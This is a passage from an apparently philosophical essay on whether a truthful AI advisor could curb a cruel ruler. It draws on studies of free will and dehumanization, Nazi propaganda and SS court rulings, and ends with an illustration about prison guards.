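An advisor can do most about the first belief. DNA tests, for example, have cleared hundreds of prisoners in the United States. Unlike a sadist, a retributivist who learns that a prisoner is innocent has a reason of his own to release him, because he wanted a guilty man to suffer. But evidence of what he did won't save a heretic who openly rejects the ruler's creed, because the ruler is already right about that and wrong only in thinking that it deserves punishment.

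Free will is a harder question. Althaus and co-authors reject retributivism partly because they think nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer. But in a 2020 survey, about 59 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that free will is possible even if earlier causes determine everything we do. A truthful advisor would have to report this disagreement, and a ruler who wanted to punish people could side with the majority.

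The ruler might not become more lenient even if the advisor persuaded him that free will does not exist. In 2014, Azim Shariff and colleagues found that students who read an argument against free will gave an imaginary killer about half the prison sentence that other students did. But when Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined many such experiments in 2022, they found that these texts weaken belief in free will only slightly, and found little evidence that they have any other effect.

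The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies free will, opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler. He insists he would never want to act on it. His case suggests that a belief about free will can restrain what a person does while leaving the wish for revenge intact. Hume also noticed that when someone injured him, he wanted that person punished, even if he gained nothing from it.

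An advisor could also ask the ruler to apply his own values consistently. Many retributivists think punishment should be proportional to the crime. Suppose the ruler thinks a murderer deserves a thousand years of pain for each victim. A tyrant who murdered a million people would then deserve a billion years of pain, but not an eternity. After hearing this, the ruler might decide against building a hell, but he would still believe that some people deserve to suffer.

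### Proving that the victims are human

Many people think that cruelty depends on the false belief that its victims are less than human. If so, an advisor could prevent much of it by proving that the victims think and feel as much as anyone else. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this in five experiments with about 1,400 Americans, reported in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. They defined dehumanization as failing to see that someone has a mind that can plan, suffer and feel emotions such as love or anger. They distinguished violence for gain, where the attacker doesn't particularly want to hurt anyone, from violence against people the attacker thinks deserve it.

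The first two experiments compared people's views of victims with the violence they approved of. People who attributed less of a mind to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments. But their approval of executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers was unrelated to how much of a mind they attributed to them. Similarly, people who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians approved more of drone strikes that killed civilians, but their view of terrorists' humanity did not predict whether they approved of killing terrorists.

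The third experiment tested cause and effect. Participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man. Others read that his name was John and that he was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, the description lowered their willingness to hurt him for money from 4.6 to 3.9. It made no difference when he was a recruiter (4.0 without it and 4.1 with it).

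In the last two experiments, participants imagined pricking someone with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 rated the person as less human than those who did not imagine hurting him. When the person was asleep and evil, participants who imagined punishing him rated him as more human. Rai and colleagues think that people who want to punish someone need him to understand what is happening to him.

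These results come from people who received 25 cents to answer questions about imagined violence. In the thumb experiment, the difference between the two motives was also only marginally significant. By contrast, *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) found that people who dehumanized offenders more recommended harsher sentences, even after accounting for their outrage. Its broader definition of dehumanization includes personality traits, which may explain the conflict, because calling someone cold or unrefined can be a way of calling him bad. A later study, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, supports this explanation. Other critics also wanted a broader definition but did not dispute the original findings, according to *Reply to Fincher et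 al* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2018).

If Rai and colleagues are right, an advisor who proves that the victims are fully human will have the most influence on people who profit from cruelty or ignore it. A ruler who works prisoners to death in a mine because he wants the copper might then feel some sympathy and look for another way to get it. A ruler who thinks the prisoners are traitors already assumes that they can plan and suffer, since he blames them for plotting and wants them to suffer. A sadist also assumes that his victims can suffer, since he would get little pleasure from torturing something that felt nothing.

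Rai and colleagues suggest that when the Nazis compared Jews to rats, the main effect may have been to make ordinary Germans less sympathetic, not to make Nazi officials hate Jews more. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, an analysis of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, found that the propaganda attributed fewer and fewer feelings to Jews in the years before the Holocaust, which fits an attempt to reduce sympathy. After the mass killing began, it attributed a greater ability to plan to them, which fits an attempt to present them as dangerous enemies who deserved to die. Proof that Jews were human would not have refuted that portrayal.

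### Doctrine as cover

A sadist who doesn't believe in an ideology may still find one useful. Althaus and co-authors point out that an ideology can let people satisfy a taste for cruelty and still think of themselves as virtuous. It also helps them avoid punishment. In October 1942, Himmler ruled on how SS courts should treat men who killed Jews without orders. The courts should normally not punish a man whose motives were purely political, but should punish one whose motives were selfish, sadistic or sexual. A sadist who killed Jews therefore had reason to claim a political motive.

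An SS court applied this distinction in May 1943 to Max Täubner, an officer whose unit had murdered hundreds of Jews in Ukraine. The judges said they were not punishing him for killing Jews as such. They sentenced him to ten years in prison, partly for the cruelty of the killings and for taking photographs and showing them to people. Himmler pardoned him in January 1945.

If Täubner's judges had stopped believing in a Jewish threat, they would have had to see him, themselves and most of their colleagues as mass murderers, which gave them a strong motive to keep believing. Racial science can still do harm when a ruler uses it only as a pretext, because other people may serve him in the belief that it is true.

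Suppose a cruel ruler has 1,000 prison guards, of whom 50 enjoy hurting people, 550 believe the prisoners are dangerous traitors, and 400 only want their pay. If a truthful AI convinced half of the believers that the prisoners were innocent, and those guards left, the ruler would lose 275 guards, more than a quarter of the force. He would still want the prisoners to suffer, but he would have fewer people to carry out his wishes. The AI would not have to talk to him, but he would have to let his guards talk to it or fail to stop them.

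The ruler could replace the guards who left with better-paid ones. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo mainly for profit, and his agents still killed and mutilated people on an enormous scale. The ruler could also frighten the remaining guards into staying. Both would take money or effort, and a guard who no longer believes the prisoners are guilty may let one escape. If machines could do the guards' work, the ruler would no longer need anyone to believe his excuse.
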